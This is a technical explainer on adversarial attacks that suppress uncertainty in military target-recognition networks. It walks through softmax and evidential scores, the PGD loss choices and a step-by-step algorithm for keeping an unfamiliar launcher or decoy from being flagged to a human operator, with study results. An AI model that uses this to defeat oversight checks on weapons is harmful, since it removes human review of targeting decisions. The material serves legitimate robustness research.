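# Adversarial attacks that suppress uncertainty on unfamiliar or disguised military targets

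## How a recognition system flags an unfamiliar target

Automatic target recognition software identifies military objects, such as vehicles, ships or aircraft, in data from cameras, radars or other sensors. Many recognisers are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled images from a fixed list of classes. An ordinary network assigns every image to one of these classes, even if the object belongs to none of them. Because no training set covers every object on a battlefield, designers can add a second output that scores how uncertain the classification is, and a rule, called a novelty flag, that rejects the image or refers it to a person when the score passes a threshold. An adversary can try to defeat the flag by altering or disguising an unfamiliar object so that the recogniser classifies it with high confidence and gives no warning.

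Machine-learning researchers call an input in-distribution, or familiar, if it resembles the training data, and out-of-distribution, or unfamiliar, if it is of a kind absent from that data. Open-set recognition is the task of classifying familiar inputs correctly while rejecting unfamiliar ones. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty of this task to the wide range of possible unknowns. War adds to the difficulty. UNIDIR, the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, warned in a release on a study by its researcher Arthur Holland Michel that the conditions of conflict obstruct data collection, and that autonomous systems will fail in ways nobody can anticipate.

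### From image to decision

Consider a recogniser that engineers have trained on four vehicle types: a tank, an armoured personnel carrier, a howitzer and a truck. A sensor records a scene, a detector finds a vehicle and cuts out that part of the image, and the network converts the cut-out into four numbers, one per class. These numbers are the logits, and a larger logit means a stronger match. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities p that add up to one:

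pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the next vehicle is a missile launcher on a truck chassis, which appears nowhere in the training data. Its logits are 1.0 for tank, 0.5 for personnel carrier, 2.0 for howitzer and 5.0 for truck. Softmax converts these into probabilities of 1.7%, 1.0%, 4.6% and 92.7%, so the system labels it "truck".

The uncertainty score comes next. The simplest one is whatever the top class leaves over, here 7.3%. A common alternative is entropy, which takes all the probabilities into account:

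H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

With four classes, entropy ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to about 1.39, when the four are equal. The launcher's entropy is 0.33. An image with probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% has an entropy of 1.28. If the threshold is 0.8, the system flags the second image but accepts the launcher as a truck, even without an adversarial attack.

Engineers often set the threshold using familiar data because they cannot collect examples of unfamiliar targets in advance. *Incremental Learning-Based Open-Set Classification of Unknown UAVs via RF Signal Semantics* (2026) does this for drones identified by their radio signals. For each known drone type, the method measures how far the known signals lie from the average for that type. It rejects a new signal if its distance exceeds the mean of those distances by three standard deviations or more. Other designers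 tune the threshold on a small sample of unknowns. Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, warn that such a threshold loses accuracy as new kinds of unknown targets appear, and that operators cannot keep recalibrating it in the field.

The system accepts the label if the score is below the threshold, and rejects it or refers the case to a person if the score is above. *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), the US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons, requires a system that cannot complete an engagement consistently with the intentions of commanders and operators to terminate the engagement or obtain more operator input before continuing. An uncertainty score is one way for software to detect that condition. The directive also requires confidence that weapons will function against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic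 and practicable countermeasures". Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a White House memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to review and update the directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* puts the deadline in early September, so the wording may have changed since.

Referring a target to a human operator also requires a working link and enough time. Just Security cites the V2U, a Russian loitering munition that Ukrainian intelligence called autonomous and that can operate where radio control is denied. A novelty flag could still stop such a weapon from attacking, but no operator could review the target.

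### Why softmax confidence is a poor flag

Softmax uses only the differences between logits, so its probabilities don't show how well any class fits. Adding 10 to every logit in the example gives 11, 10.5, 12 and 15 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. A real truck might produce the larger set and the launcher the smaller one, and the recogniser would report 92.7% for both. *Evidence-Guided Unknown Rejection for High-Confidence Near-Known Unknowns* (2026) likewise notes that because the probabilities must sum to one, the network has to divide them among the known classes even when none is an adequate match. In the paper's test on CUB, a set of bird photographs, a classifier built on the image model DINOv2 wrongly accepted 16% of all unknown images and 44% of those with a confidence of at least 90%.

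Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, point out that the exponential in the softmax formula also inflates the probability of the leading class. They gradually rotated a handwritten digit 1 and tested LeNet, an early image-recognition network, on it. LeNet classified the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, with quite high softmax probabilities for these wrong answers.

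Tests on synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images are closer to military use than tests on digits and birds. SAR forms an image by combining radar echoes collected along a flight path. The standard public test set, MSTAR, contains SAR images of ten vehicle types. Lee and Kim trained a network on five of them, a self-propelled howitzer and four armoured vehicles, and treated the other five, including two tanks and a bulldozer, as unknown. Over 3,502 test images, the highest softmax probability separated the known vehicles from the unknown ones fairly well. When they swapped the two groups and retrained, the boundary became much less distinct, although the best threshold hardly changed. A flag that works against one set of unknown vehicles can therefore fail against another. Even these results overstate how well the method would work in the field, because Lee and Kim computed the best threshold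 afterwards from all the test images, including the unknowns, which a fielded system could not do.

### Noise, overlap and lack of knowledge

Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or from classes that overlap in the data. A distant vehicle that fills only a few pixels might be a tank or a howitzer, and more training images would not settle which. *Evaluating Robustness of Predictive Uncertainty Estimation* (Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a fair coin, where a model that predicts heads with a probability of 50% has nothing left to learn. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data could reduce it. Uncertainty about the launcher is epistemic, because a few hundred labelled images would make launchers a familiar class.

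A novelty flag requires a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but softmax probabilities express only aleatoric uncertainty. A blurred tank and a wholly unfamiliar object may both be scored as 50% tank and 50% howitzer, so entropy computed from those probabilities cannot distinguish them. A flag that relies on entropy may send operators many images of blurred tanks while accepting a sharp image of an unfamiliar launcher.

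Three families of methods are designed to do better. Evidential networks output, in a single pass, the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over the class probabilities, so uncertainty is high when there is little evidence for any class. Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and Bayesian neural networks average the predictions of several networks, or of one network under many settings of its weights, and use the disagreement among those predictions as the uncertainty score. Distance-based methods measure how far the network's internal features for an image are from those for the training data.

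### Measuring how well a flag works

To measure how well a recogniser flags unfamiliar targets, testers give it familiar and unfamiliar inputs and record the score of each. *A Global Model Approach to Robust Few-Shot SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) uses a test similar to the four-vehicle example. It trains the recogniser on seven randomly chosen MSTAR vehicle types and treats the remaining three as unfamiliar. With more training images per class, the recogniser became markedly better at detecting the three held-out types, but its detection of other unfamiliar data stayed roughly constant.

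*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) distinguishes near unfamiliar inputs, which differ from the training data mainly in meaning, from far ones, which also differ in general appearance and are typically easier to detect. A launcher among trucks is a near case. A test that uses only far cases, such as photographs of textures, would overstate how well the system flags the launcher.

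Suppose a small test gives four familiar images uncertainty scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.7, and four unfamiliar images scores of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9. A high score indicates an unfamiliar image, though some papers, including the one by Stoica and colleagues, reverse the scale. With a threshold of 0.5, the system flags three of the four unfamiliar images and raises one false alarm. Three summary measures avoid relying on a single hand-picked threshold.

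AUROC is the chance that a random unfamiliar input scores higher than a random familiar one. Here, the unfamiliar image scores higher in 14 of the 16 possible pairs, so AUROC is 87.5%, compared with 50% for guessing.

AUC-PR is the area under the precision-recall curve. Precision is the share of flagged images that really are unfamiliar, and recall is the share of unfamiliar images that the flag catches. As the threshold falls from its highest value, precision at each newly caught unfamiliar image is 100%, 100%, 75% and 80%, which average 89%. Guessing gives an AUC-PR equal to the proportion of unfamiliar images in the test, so figures from tests with different proportions are not comparable. Kopetzki and colleagues prefer AUC-PR when one group of images is much larger than the other.

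The false-positive rate at 95% detection, or FPR95, is the share of familiar inputs that the system flags when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of unfamiliar ones. In the example, the system must catch all four unfamiliar images, which requires a threshold of 0.4 and causes one false alarm among the four familiar images, a rate of 25%. Some researchers swap the groups and report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the system accepts when it accepts 95% of familiar ones. A lower rate is better under both definitions.

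Now let an adversary alter the four unfamiliar objects so that their scores fall to 0.05, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.35.

| | AUROC | AUC-PR | FPR95 | Unfamiliar images caught at threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 87.5% | 89% | 25% | 3 of 4 |
| After the attack | 37.5% | 50% | 100% | 0 of 4 |

An AUROC below 50% means that the unfamiliar objects now look more familiar to the recogniser than real members of the known classes do.

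The operators' workload depends on both these figures and how often unfamiliar vehicles appear. If one vehicle in a hundred is unfamiliar, a system that flags 95% of unfamiliar vehicles and 25% of familiar ones raises about 26 false alarms for every correct one. Operators would have good reason to raise the threshold for flagging, which would make it easier for an adversary to keep a target from being flagged.

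### What the adversary can change and know

Most experiments limit the attacker to adding a change δ whose size, measured by a stated norm, is at most a perturbation budget ε (epsilon). Under the maximum norm, a budget of 8/255 means that no pixel may change by more than 8 of the 255 steps between black and white. The Euclidean norm limits the combined change, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the usual attack, takes repeated small steps in the direction that most improves the attacker's objective, and brings δ back within the budget whenever a step exceeds it.

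Such budgets apply to an attacker who edits pixels after the sensor has recorded them. An army using paint, netting or metal reflectors can change a vehicle's appearance drastically, but only on and around the vehicle, and the changes have to keep working as angle, range and weather vary. An attack or defence that works at a tiny ε may therefore not work when the attacker uses paint.

Attackers also differ in what they know, which is one of the criteria that NIST (2025), the US standards institute, uses to classify attacks. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and gradients, perhaps from a captured munition. A black-box attacker doesn't have them, and may instead build the attack on a substitute model and rely on transfer, meaning that an attack built for one model also works on another. An adaptive adversary knows which uncertainty estimator or defence the system uses and optimises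 against it. This doesn't require the weights. For example, someone who has read that a recogniser uses a deep ensemble can train their own ensemble and develop attacks against it.

### Four things an adversary may want

A tank crew may want only to avoid detection. If their camouflage works, the detector crops no image for the network to score, so the system never checks whether the target is unfamiliar, and the threat goes unnoticed.

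In a label attack, the recogniser still detects a familiar object but misclassifies it, for example as a truck when it is a tank. The tank may then escape attack. The reverse error may cause a truck to be fired on.

Another adversary may want to raise uncertainty. *Adversarial Attacks Against Uncertainty Quantification* (Ledda, Angioni and colleagues, 2023) calls this an underconfidence attack and classes it as a threat to availability, because people stop using outputs that all look unreliable. If every tank sets off the flag, operators get more referrals than they can handle, and a weapon that must stop when its uncertainty score is high never completes an engagement. The attacker needs little expertise. In an example from *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (2024), someone with no medical knowledge alters a patient's data to make a diagnostic system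 more uncertain, without knowing the correct diagnosis.

In uncertainty suppression, the adversary lowers the score of an unfamiliar object until it falls below the threshold for flagging. Ledda and colleagues call the general form an overconfidence attack and class it as a threat to integrity that mainly affects wrong predictions and unfamiliar inputs. They note that success is hard to define because no image comes with a correct uncertainty value against which to check the estimate. They reason that high uncertainty should go with a high chance of error, so an attack succeeds when it breaks that link. Success is simpler to test for a novelty flag, because the altered object's score either falls below the threshold or does not.

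Suppose the unaltered launcher would produce the entropy of 1.28 and be sent to an operator. The adversary alters it until the entropy is 0.33 and the label is "truck". The image then never reaches an operator, who might have recognised a missile launcher at a glance. The same method can work for a decoy, which is also absent from the training data. If the recogniser labels it a tank with high confidence, the defender may fire a munition at it and reveal a position. The adversary doesn't need to imitate one particular class perfectly in either case, because any confident answer that suits the purpose will keep the image from reaching a person.

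## How a perturbation turns an uncertain prediction into a confident one

An adversary who wants to suppress uncertainty has an optimisation problem to solve. Given an unfamiliar input x, a recogniser f and an uncertainty score U, the adversary looks for the change δ that makes the score as low as possible within the perturbation budget ε:

minimise U(f(x + δ)) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

If the lowest score an attacker can reach within the budget is below the threshold, the novelty flag can fail on that input. This lowest score usually can't be computed exactly for a large neural network, so attackers follow gradients and keep the best change they find. A change that brings the score below the threshold proves that the flag can fail, but if the search finds none, a better search might still succeed.

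### Choosing what to minimise

The obvious loss is the score itself, for example entropy. Zeng, Yue and colleagues (2022), in *On Attacking Out-Domain Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Neural Networks*, chose another: the cross-entropy towards the class that the model already ranks first. If that class is k, the loss is

L = −ln pₖ

Suppose the recogniser gives the missile launcher probabilities of 40% for truck, 30% for howitzer, 20% for tank and 10% for personnel carrier. The loss falls from 0.92 to 0.08 when the attack raises the truck probability to 92.7%. Because the probabilities sum to one, raising one towards 100% lowers the others towards zero, so entropy also falls towards zero.

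The two losses change the logits differently at the start. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to logit j is pⱼ for every class except k, and pₖ − 1 for class k. The gradient of the entropy H is −pⱼ(ln pⱼ + H). An attack moves against the gradient, which for the launcher gives these pushes:

| | Truck | Howitzer | Tank | Personnel carrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 40% | 30% | 20% | 10% |
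| Push from cross-entropy | +0.60 | −0.30 | −0.20 | −0.10 |
| Push from entropy | +0.15 | +0.02 | −0.07 | −0.10 |

Minimizing cross-entropy toward the truck label raises the truck logit and lowers the logit of the next most likely class, howitzer, the most. Minimizing entropy at first raises the howitzer logit slightly too, because making the two least likely classes even less likely also reduces uncertainty. When all classes are equally probable, the entropy gradient is zero, so an attack that follows it has no starting direction.

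A third option is the distance to a confident distribution of the attacker's choice. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, measured this distance by the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the attacker's distribution q and the model's output p:

KL(q‖p) = Σⱼ qⱼ ln(qⱼ / pⱼ)

If q puts 100% on class k, the loss reduces to −ln pₖ, which Zeng and colleagues used. A softer q, such as 93% truck and 5% howitzer, would let the attacker imitate the model's output for a real truck, in case the defender also checks for implausibly high confidence. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* describes a related method that gives every input a random confidence goal, which makes the attack weaker but harder to detect.

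Ledda and colleagues compared two attacks on networks that use dropout to produce many predictions per image. One minimised the variance among the predictions, which was itself the epistemic uncertainty score. The other, which they call a stabilising attack, minimised the cross-entropy between the average prediction and its own top class. The stabilising attack lowered both the variance and the entropy further than the attack on the variance did. An adversary may therefore not need to know exactly how a defender computes the uncertainty score, because a loss that reinforces the top class can lower several scores at once.

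### The algorithm

Zeng and colleagues minimise the cross-entropy with projected gradient descent:

1. Copy the unfamiliar image x to x′.
2. Run the recogniser on x′ and take the most probable class as k.
3. Compute −ln pₖ and its gradient with respect to every pixel of x′.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step η in the direction that lowers the loss. Only the sign of each pixel's gradient matters.
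5. Bring any pixel that has moved further than ε from its original value back to that limit.
6. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, ten in most of their tests, and return x′.

The attack takes little computation because step 2 only has to increase the lead of the class that already scores highest. The attacker doesn't have to try out classes or push the image across a decision boundary. Zeng and colleagues argue that other classes may lie further away, so a targeted attack might need a longer path. The attack also doesn't need a correct label, which an unfamiliar object would not have. The attacker does need to know that the object is unfamiliar to the recogniser, which the crew of a new launcher could reasonably assume.

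The method requires gradients from the uncertainty score back to the pixels. Some estimators draw random samples, which would normally block the gradient. For one of these, Zeng and colleagues used the reparametrisation trick, which rewrites each random draw as fixed noise that the network shifts and scales, so the gradient can pass through.

### A worked example

An example small enough to calculate by hand shows how tiny changes add up. A logistic model separates trucks from tanks using 1,000 pixel values between 0 and 1. It multiplies each value by a weight of +0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results to get a logit, z. The probability of "truck" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

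An unfamiliar object produces a logit of 0.2, which gives a truck probability of 0.55 and an entropy of 0.69 nats, almost the maximum for two classes. The attacker raises every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.05 and lowers every other pixel by 0.05. Each change adds 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 to the logit, so all 1,000 add 2.5.

| | Logit | Probability of "truck" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.69 |
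| After | 2.7 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Random noise of the same size would typically change the logit by only about 0.08. Each pixel would still move up or down by 0.05, but most of the contributions would cancel.

The example also shows that an attacker needs a smaller perturbation budget to make the model confident in the class it already favors. The model is at least 90% confident in "truck" when the logit is 2.2 or higher, and in "tank" when it is −2.2 or lower. If the logit starts at 0.2, the attacker needs a budget of 0.040 for "truck" and 0.048 for "tank". If it starts at 1, where the model is 73% confident in "truck", the budgets are 0.024 and 0.064.

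Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed this account in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), attributing adversarial attacks to linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces. They also applied it to "rubbish" inputs, which a person would place in none of the training classes. Deep networks are less linear than the logistic model, however. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its attacked version lie in different linear regions of the network, and that the network is more non-linear along the direction of the attack than along a random one. The arithmetic above therefore explains why small changes add up but doesn't predict how far a deep network's logits will move. This non-linearity is also a reason to take many small steps, since the best direction changes along the way.

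### Why unfamiliar inputs are easy to push

Training adjusts a network's weights until its probabilities fit the training images. If those images include no launchers, the training loss has no term for launchers, so the network's confidence when it sees one depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this extrapolation leads to near-certain predictions in ReLU networks, a common type of network. The units in a ReLU network output zero for a negative input and pass a positive input on unchanged. The network therefore divides the space of possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

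The proof follows an input x as a growing factor α multiplies it. Because the regions are finite in number and convex, the scaled input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class j is

zⱼ = α(vⱼ · x) + aⱼ

where vⱼ and aⱼ are fixed for that region. The class with the largest slope vⱼ · x pulls ahead, its lead grows in proportion to α, and its softmax probability approaches 100%. With two classes, equal constants and slopes that differ by 0.5, confidence is 62% at α = 1 and 99.3% at α = 10. The theorem holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical vⱼ in the region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to correct overconfidence, only postpones the effect.

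Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. To test what happens within that limit, they took networks trained on four sets of small images, multiplied random noise by α until the network was 99.9% confident, and then brought the pixels back into the valid range. Each network was still more than 95% confident on at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

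They also ran an uncertainty-suppression attack on noise images, with 200 steps of PGD and a budget of 0.3 per pixel. For one network, trained on CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle), the attack raised mean confidence on noise from 82.5% to 100% and cut AUROC from 82.7% to 3.5%. The altered images still looked like noise. A budget of 0.3 is very large, about 76 of the 255 brightness steps, though paint can change a vehicle as much.

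Hein and colleagues then tried to fix the problem by changing how they trained the network. Training a CIFAR-10 network to be unsure about ordinary noise cut its confidence on such noise to 10%, but an attack still raised it to 98.5%. When they trained the network on attacked noise instead, its confidence under attack was only 11.2%, and its error rate on real test images did not rise. Without any attack, the change in training also raised AUROC for photographs of house numbers from 85.0% to 98.1%. But it did not help with CIFAR-100, a set of photographs similar to CIFAR-10 with different classes, where AUROC was 85.6% before the change and 85.2% after it. A new vehicle among known vehicles is more like the CIFAR-100 case than like noise or house numbers.

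*Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) changes the architecture by adding an extra class, and proves that this class outweighs the original ones far from the data. This prevents the arbitrarily high confidence that Hein and colleagues proved can occur there. But a disguised launcher may not be far from the data, since it may share its chassis, wheels and background with the trucks in the training set.

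### From familiar images to an open world

Most research on adversarial attacks starts from familiar images, as does an influential attack on uncertainty in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021). The attack takes one gradient step that lowers the model's confidence if its label is correct and raises it if the label is wrong. If the step changes the label, the attack halves the step and tries again. Accuracy therefore stays the same, so a defender who monitors only accuracy doesn't notice the attack. In one example, a network labelled a picture of binoculars as a tank with low confidence. After the attack, it was more confident that the binoculars were a tank than that a real tank was.

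When the attacker had white-box access and a budget of 0.005, little more than one brightness step in 255, nearly all of the most confident fifth of EfficientNetB0's predictions were wrong. The attack also transferred from other networks. When Galil and El-Yaniv built it on ten networks of a different design, EfficientNetB0's average error rate over all possible rejection thresholds rose from 6.9% to 18.5% at the same budget. The attacker normally needs each image's correct label, or a good substitute, to decide whether to raise or lower the confidence. Someone who only wants to hide an unfamiliar object doesn't need it, because any confident label for that object is wrong.

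Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019), in *Better the Devil you Know*, had already studied open-world evasion attacks, their term for attacks that start from unfamiliar images. They altered each image until the network assigned it to a randomly chosen class. This is harder than the attack by Zeng and colleagues because the chosen class is never the network's original prediction. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 had a mean confidence of 53% on unaltered unfamiliar images and 100% on altered ones.

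They also tested ODIN, a detector that rescales the logits and slightly adjusts the input to separate familiar from unfamiliar images. With its threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, ODIN caught more than 78% of the unaltered images from every unfamiliar set. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, it missed between 69% and 82% of altered images from four unfamiliar sets, including internet photographs and handwritten digits, and at 16/255 it missed at least 97%. ODIN missed only 4% of altered random noise images even at the larger budget, but the attack succeeded with noise almost every time on a network with a different architecture.

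A second detector relies on a network trained to give uniform probabilities to synthetic images near the class boundaries. It missed fewer of the altered images, at most 47.5%, but the attack's search must have failed to find changes that would have fooled it. The miss rate stayed well short of 100% even when Sehwag and colleagues removed the limit on the perturbation, although an attacker without a limit could replace the whole image with a familiar one, which the detector would accept 95% of the time. They suspected that the network's gradients gave the attack too little information.

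Adversarial training, which adds attacked images to the training data, protected familiar images much better than unfamiliar ones. At a perturbation size of 8/255, attacks on a CIFAR-10 network trained this way reached a randomly chosen target class for 22.9% of familiar images, 54.9% of photographs from an unfamiliar set, and 87.9% of random noise images. The training had made the network more stable near its training images than elsewhere. When the attacks targeted the least probable class instead, success fell to 11.3% for the unfamiliar photographs and 7.1% for noise. These figures support the argument that the choice of target class largely determines how difficult an attack is.

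Two further tests came closer to real use. In one, Sehwag and colleagues attacked a commercial content-moderation service without access to its weights. They made it classify 30 harmless images into categories such as "explicit" or "drugs", using about 3,000 queries per attack on average. An enemy could send that many queries to a captured munition but could hardly do so with one in flight.

In the other, they printed logos and made-up signs that a traffic-sign recogniser had not been trained on. They optimised each design over random lighting, angles and sizes so that it would still work when photographed. They allowed any change to the made-up signs inside a fixed outline, and the recogniser classified these as the intended traffic sign in 95.2% of cases. An adversary who paints a panel on a vehicle has similar freedom, but a flat roadside sign is much easier to use for this attack than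 a vehicle viewed from above at long range.

### Four uncertainty estimators under attack

Zeng and colleagues applied their algorithm to estimators designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs. They trained one group of models on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and tested them on notMNIST, which contains the letters A to J in various fonts. They trained a second group on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers. The models rejected any image whose highest class probability was below 90%.

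The estimators were a deep ensemble and three single-network methods, DUQ, DUE and SNGP, which are meant to lose confidence as an input moves away from the training data. Zeng and colleagues also tested ensembles adversarially trained at a smaller and a larger budget. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images each model rejected, first without an attack and then at three increasing budgets.

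| Estimator | Letters, at budgets of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 | House numbers, at budgets of 0, 0.016, 0.031 and 0.063 |
|---|---|---|
| SNGP | 80, 17, 12, 11 | 90, 2, 2, 0 |
| DUQ | 98, 78, 48, 40 | 100, 72, 13, 4 |
| DUE | 69, 1, 0, 0 | 95, 81, 80, 82 |
| Deep ensemble | 44, 26, 22, 21 | 53, 39, 59, 76 |
| Ensemble, smaller training budget | 60, 44, 40, 41 | 93, 65, 48, 42 |
| Ensemble, larger training budget | 65, 52, 47, 57 | 98, 90, 80, 70 |

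SNGP almost stopped rejecting house numbers at a perturbation budget of 0.016, about 4 of 255 brightness steps, and the mean entropy of its predictions fell from 1.04 to 0.04. DUQ still rejected 72% of the images at that budget but only 4% at four times the budget, so a test at the smaller budget alone would have overstated its robustness. DUE did badly on letters and well on house numbers, so a good result on one pair of data sets is poor evidence about another. That matters for a military buyer, who would have to test with whatever foreign vehicles were available.

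The ensemble results are the weakest part of the study. Zeng and colleagues trained some of the ensembles on single-step attacks, so to keep the comparison fair they attacked all the ensembles with one step instead of ten. With this attack, the ordinary ensemble's rejection rate on house numbers rose from 39% to 76% as the budget increased. (Another table gives 43% for the smallest budget.) Zeng and colleagues suggest that the best budget differs between data sets.

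A weak attack explains the rise better. A budget of 0.063 allows every change that a budget of 0.016 does, so an attacker with the larger budget could reuse the smaller change and get the rejection rate down to 39% again. The best possible attack therefore never becomes less effective as the budget grows. But a single large step can, because it follows the gradient at the starting point far beyond the area where that gradient is reliable. Galil and El-Yaniv saw the same pattern in their single-step attack, which for some thresholds did more harm at 0.005 than at 0.05, and they proposed smaller, repeated steps to fix this.

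Ledda and colleagues trained ensembles of five networks on CIFAR-10, gave them a mixture of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 images, and attacked the unfamiliar CIFAR-100 images with 150 steps of projected gradient descent (PGD). At a perturbation budget of 8/255, the ensembles rejected familiar images before unfamiliar ones. The rising rejection rates that Zeng and colleagues measured are therefore not evidence that ensembles resist a determined attacker.

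The study has two other limitations as a guide to how a working flag would perform. It doesn't report how many familiar images each model rejected at the 90% threshold. DUQ rejected every unaltered house-number image, but it may also have rejected many ordinary CIFAR-10 images, in which case the threshold would be too strict to use in the field. The 90% threshold also isn't equivalent across estimators, because an ensemble averages probabilities while DUQ's distances have to be rescaled into probabilities.

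Both pairs of data sets are also far cases. A new launcher among known trucks is a near case, where the model would probably start out more confident and the attack would need a smaller perturbation. The attacks were digital and white-box, and the images were tiny. The results show that these estimators have no built-in resistance to uncertainty suppression, but not how much paint a crew would need to produce the same effect on a real vehicle.

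### Why some attacks raise uncertainty instead

Some studies have found that adversarial attacks make a model less certain, which might suggest that an uncertainty score can expose them. For example, *Uncertainty Quantification In Surface Landmines and UXO Classification Using MC Dropout* (2025) reports label attacks on a classifier for images of landmines and unexploded ordnance, which estimated its uncertainty from repeated predictions with dropout. The attacks caused misclassifications but also raised the uncertainty significantly.

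Other label attacks have made models more confident instead. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026), softmax confidence was worse than chance at telling attacked images from clean ones, because the attack made the models very confident in the wrong class. AUROC was 37% at a budget of 2/255 and 2.3% at 8/255. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) similarly reports that label attacks at 1/255 lowered the entropy of CLIP, a model that matches images with text, on most of 16 data sets.

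Ledda and colleagues offer an explanation that fits both results. A label attack must first push a correctly classified image to the boundary between two classes, where uncertainty is highest. If the attack continues past the boundary, the model increasingly favors the wrong class and uncertainty falls again.

Suppose, for example, that the logistic model gives a familiar truck a logit of 3, which corresponds to a probability of 95% and an entropy of 0.19. A sign step of 0.07 per pixel lowers the logit to −0.5, which changes the label to "tank" but raises the entropy to 0.66, so an uncertainty flag would probably catch the image. A step of 0.12 lowers the logit to −3, where the label is still "tank" but the entropy is back to 0.19.

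An attack therefore tends to produce an uncertain prediction if it stops as soon as the label changes, but not if it continues past that point. The attacks in the landmine test aimed only for a wrong label, so the test does not measure how well dropout would work against an attacker who also minimised uncertainty. An unfamiliar object makes the attacker's task even simpler, because it often starts near a decision boundary and the attacker can move it away in whichever direction is easier.

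## Evidential networks

An evidential network outputs an amount of evidence for each class instead of softmax probabilities. It can therefore output little evidence for every class, which softmax cannot do. It needs only one pass per image, which is an advantage over an ensemble on a munition's small computer. The US Army Research Laboratory and the UK Ministry of Defence funded the version that Sensoy and colleagues proposed in 2018. Lance Kaplan, one of Sensoy's two coauthors, worked at the Army laboratory.

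### From evidence to uncertainty

For each class k, the network outputs evidence eₖ, which is zero or more. Four formulas turn the evidence for K classes into probabilities and an uncertainty score:

αₖ = eₖ + 1

S = Σⱼ αⱼ

pₖ = αₖ / S

u = K / S

The α values are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which gives a density to every possible set of class probabilities. With no evidence, every set is equally likely, S equals K, and u is 1. As evidence accumulates, the density concentrates around the probabilities pₖ, and u falls towards zero. Out of a total of 1, the network assigns eₖ/S to each class k and leaves u, which researchers often call the vacuity, unassigned.

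The table applies the formulas to the four-vehicle recogniser.

| Image | Evidence | S | Vacuity | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered launcher | 0.1 for each class | 4.4 | 0.91 | 25% |
| Blurred tank | 18 for tank, 18 for howitzer | 40 | 0.10 | 47.5% |
| Launcher after an attack | 36 for truck | 40 | 0.10 | 92.5% |

The network assigns the blurred tank plenty of evidence but splits it between two classes, so vacuity is low even though the label is uncertain. The unaltered launcher gets hardly any evidence, so a vacuity flag catches it. But if an attack raises the launcher's truck evidence to 36 and reduces the rest to zero, the launcher gets the same output as a real truck with 36 units of evidence.

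The attacker doesn't have to go that far. If the threshold is a vacuity of 0.5, the score drops below it once S exceeds 8, which takes just over 4 units of evidence in total, split among the classes in any way. If they all go to "truck", the truck probability is about 63%.

Many studies use another score, the differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which measures how widely the density spreads:

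h = Σₖ ln Γ(αₖ) − ln Γ(S) − Σₖ (αₖ − 1)(ψ(αₖ) − ψ(S))

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions, and ψ is the derivative of its logarithm. The attack in the table lowers h from −1.80 to −8.07. The score has an exact formula, so the defender can compute it quickly, and an attacker with the weights can differentiate it just as quickly.

Two technical details can make such an attack look weaker than it is. The gradient of h is zero when there is no evidence for any class, so the search has no initial direction for the most unfamiliar objects. Sensoy and colleagues also suggest ending the network with a ReLU, which turns every negative output into zero evidence. If all the outputs are negative, a small change to the image leaves the evidence at zero, and gradient descent stalls. An attacker can avoid both problems by raising the outputs that feed the ReLU.

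### How training sets the evidence

For each training image, Sensoy and colleagues minimise the squared error of the probabilities plus their variance:

L = Σₖ (yₖ − pₖ)² + Σₖ pₖ(1 − pₖ) / (S + 1)

where yₖ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. For a truck image, the loss is 0.90 with no evidence and 0.01 with 36 units of truck evidence, so training increases the evidence for trucks. A second term penalises evidence for wrong classes. It pulls the total evidence towards zero for training images that the network cannot classify correctly.

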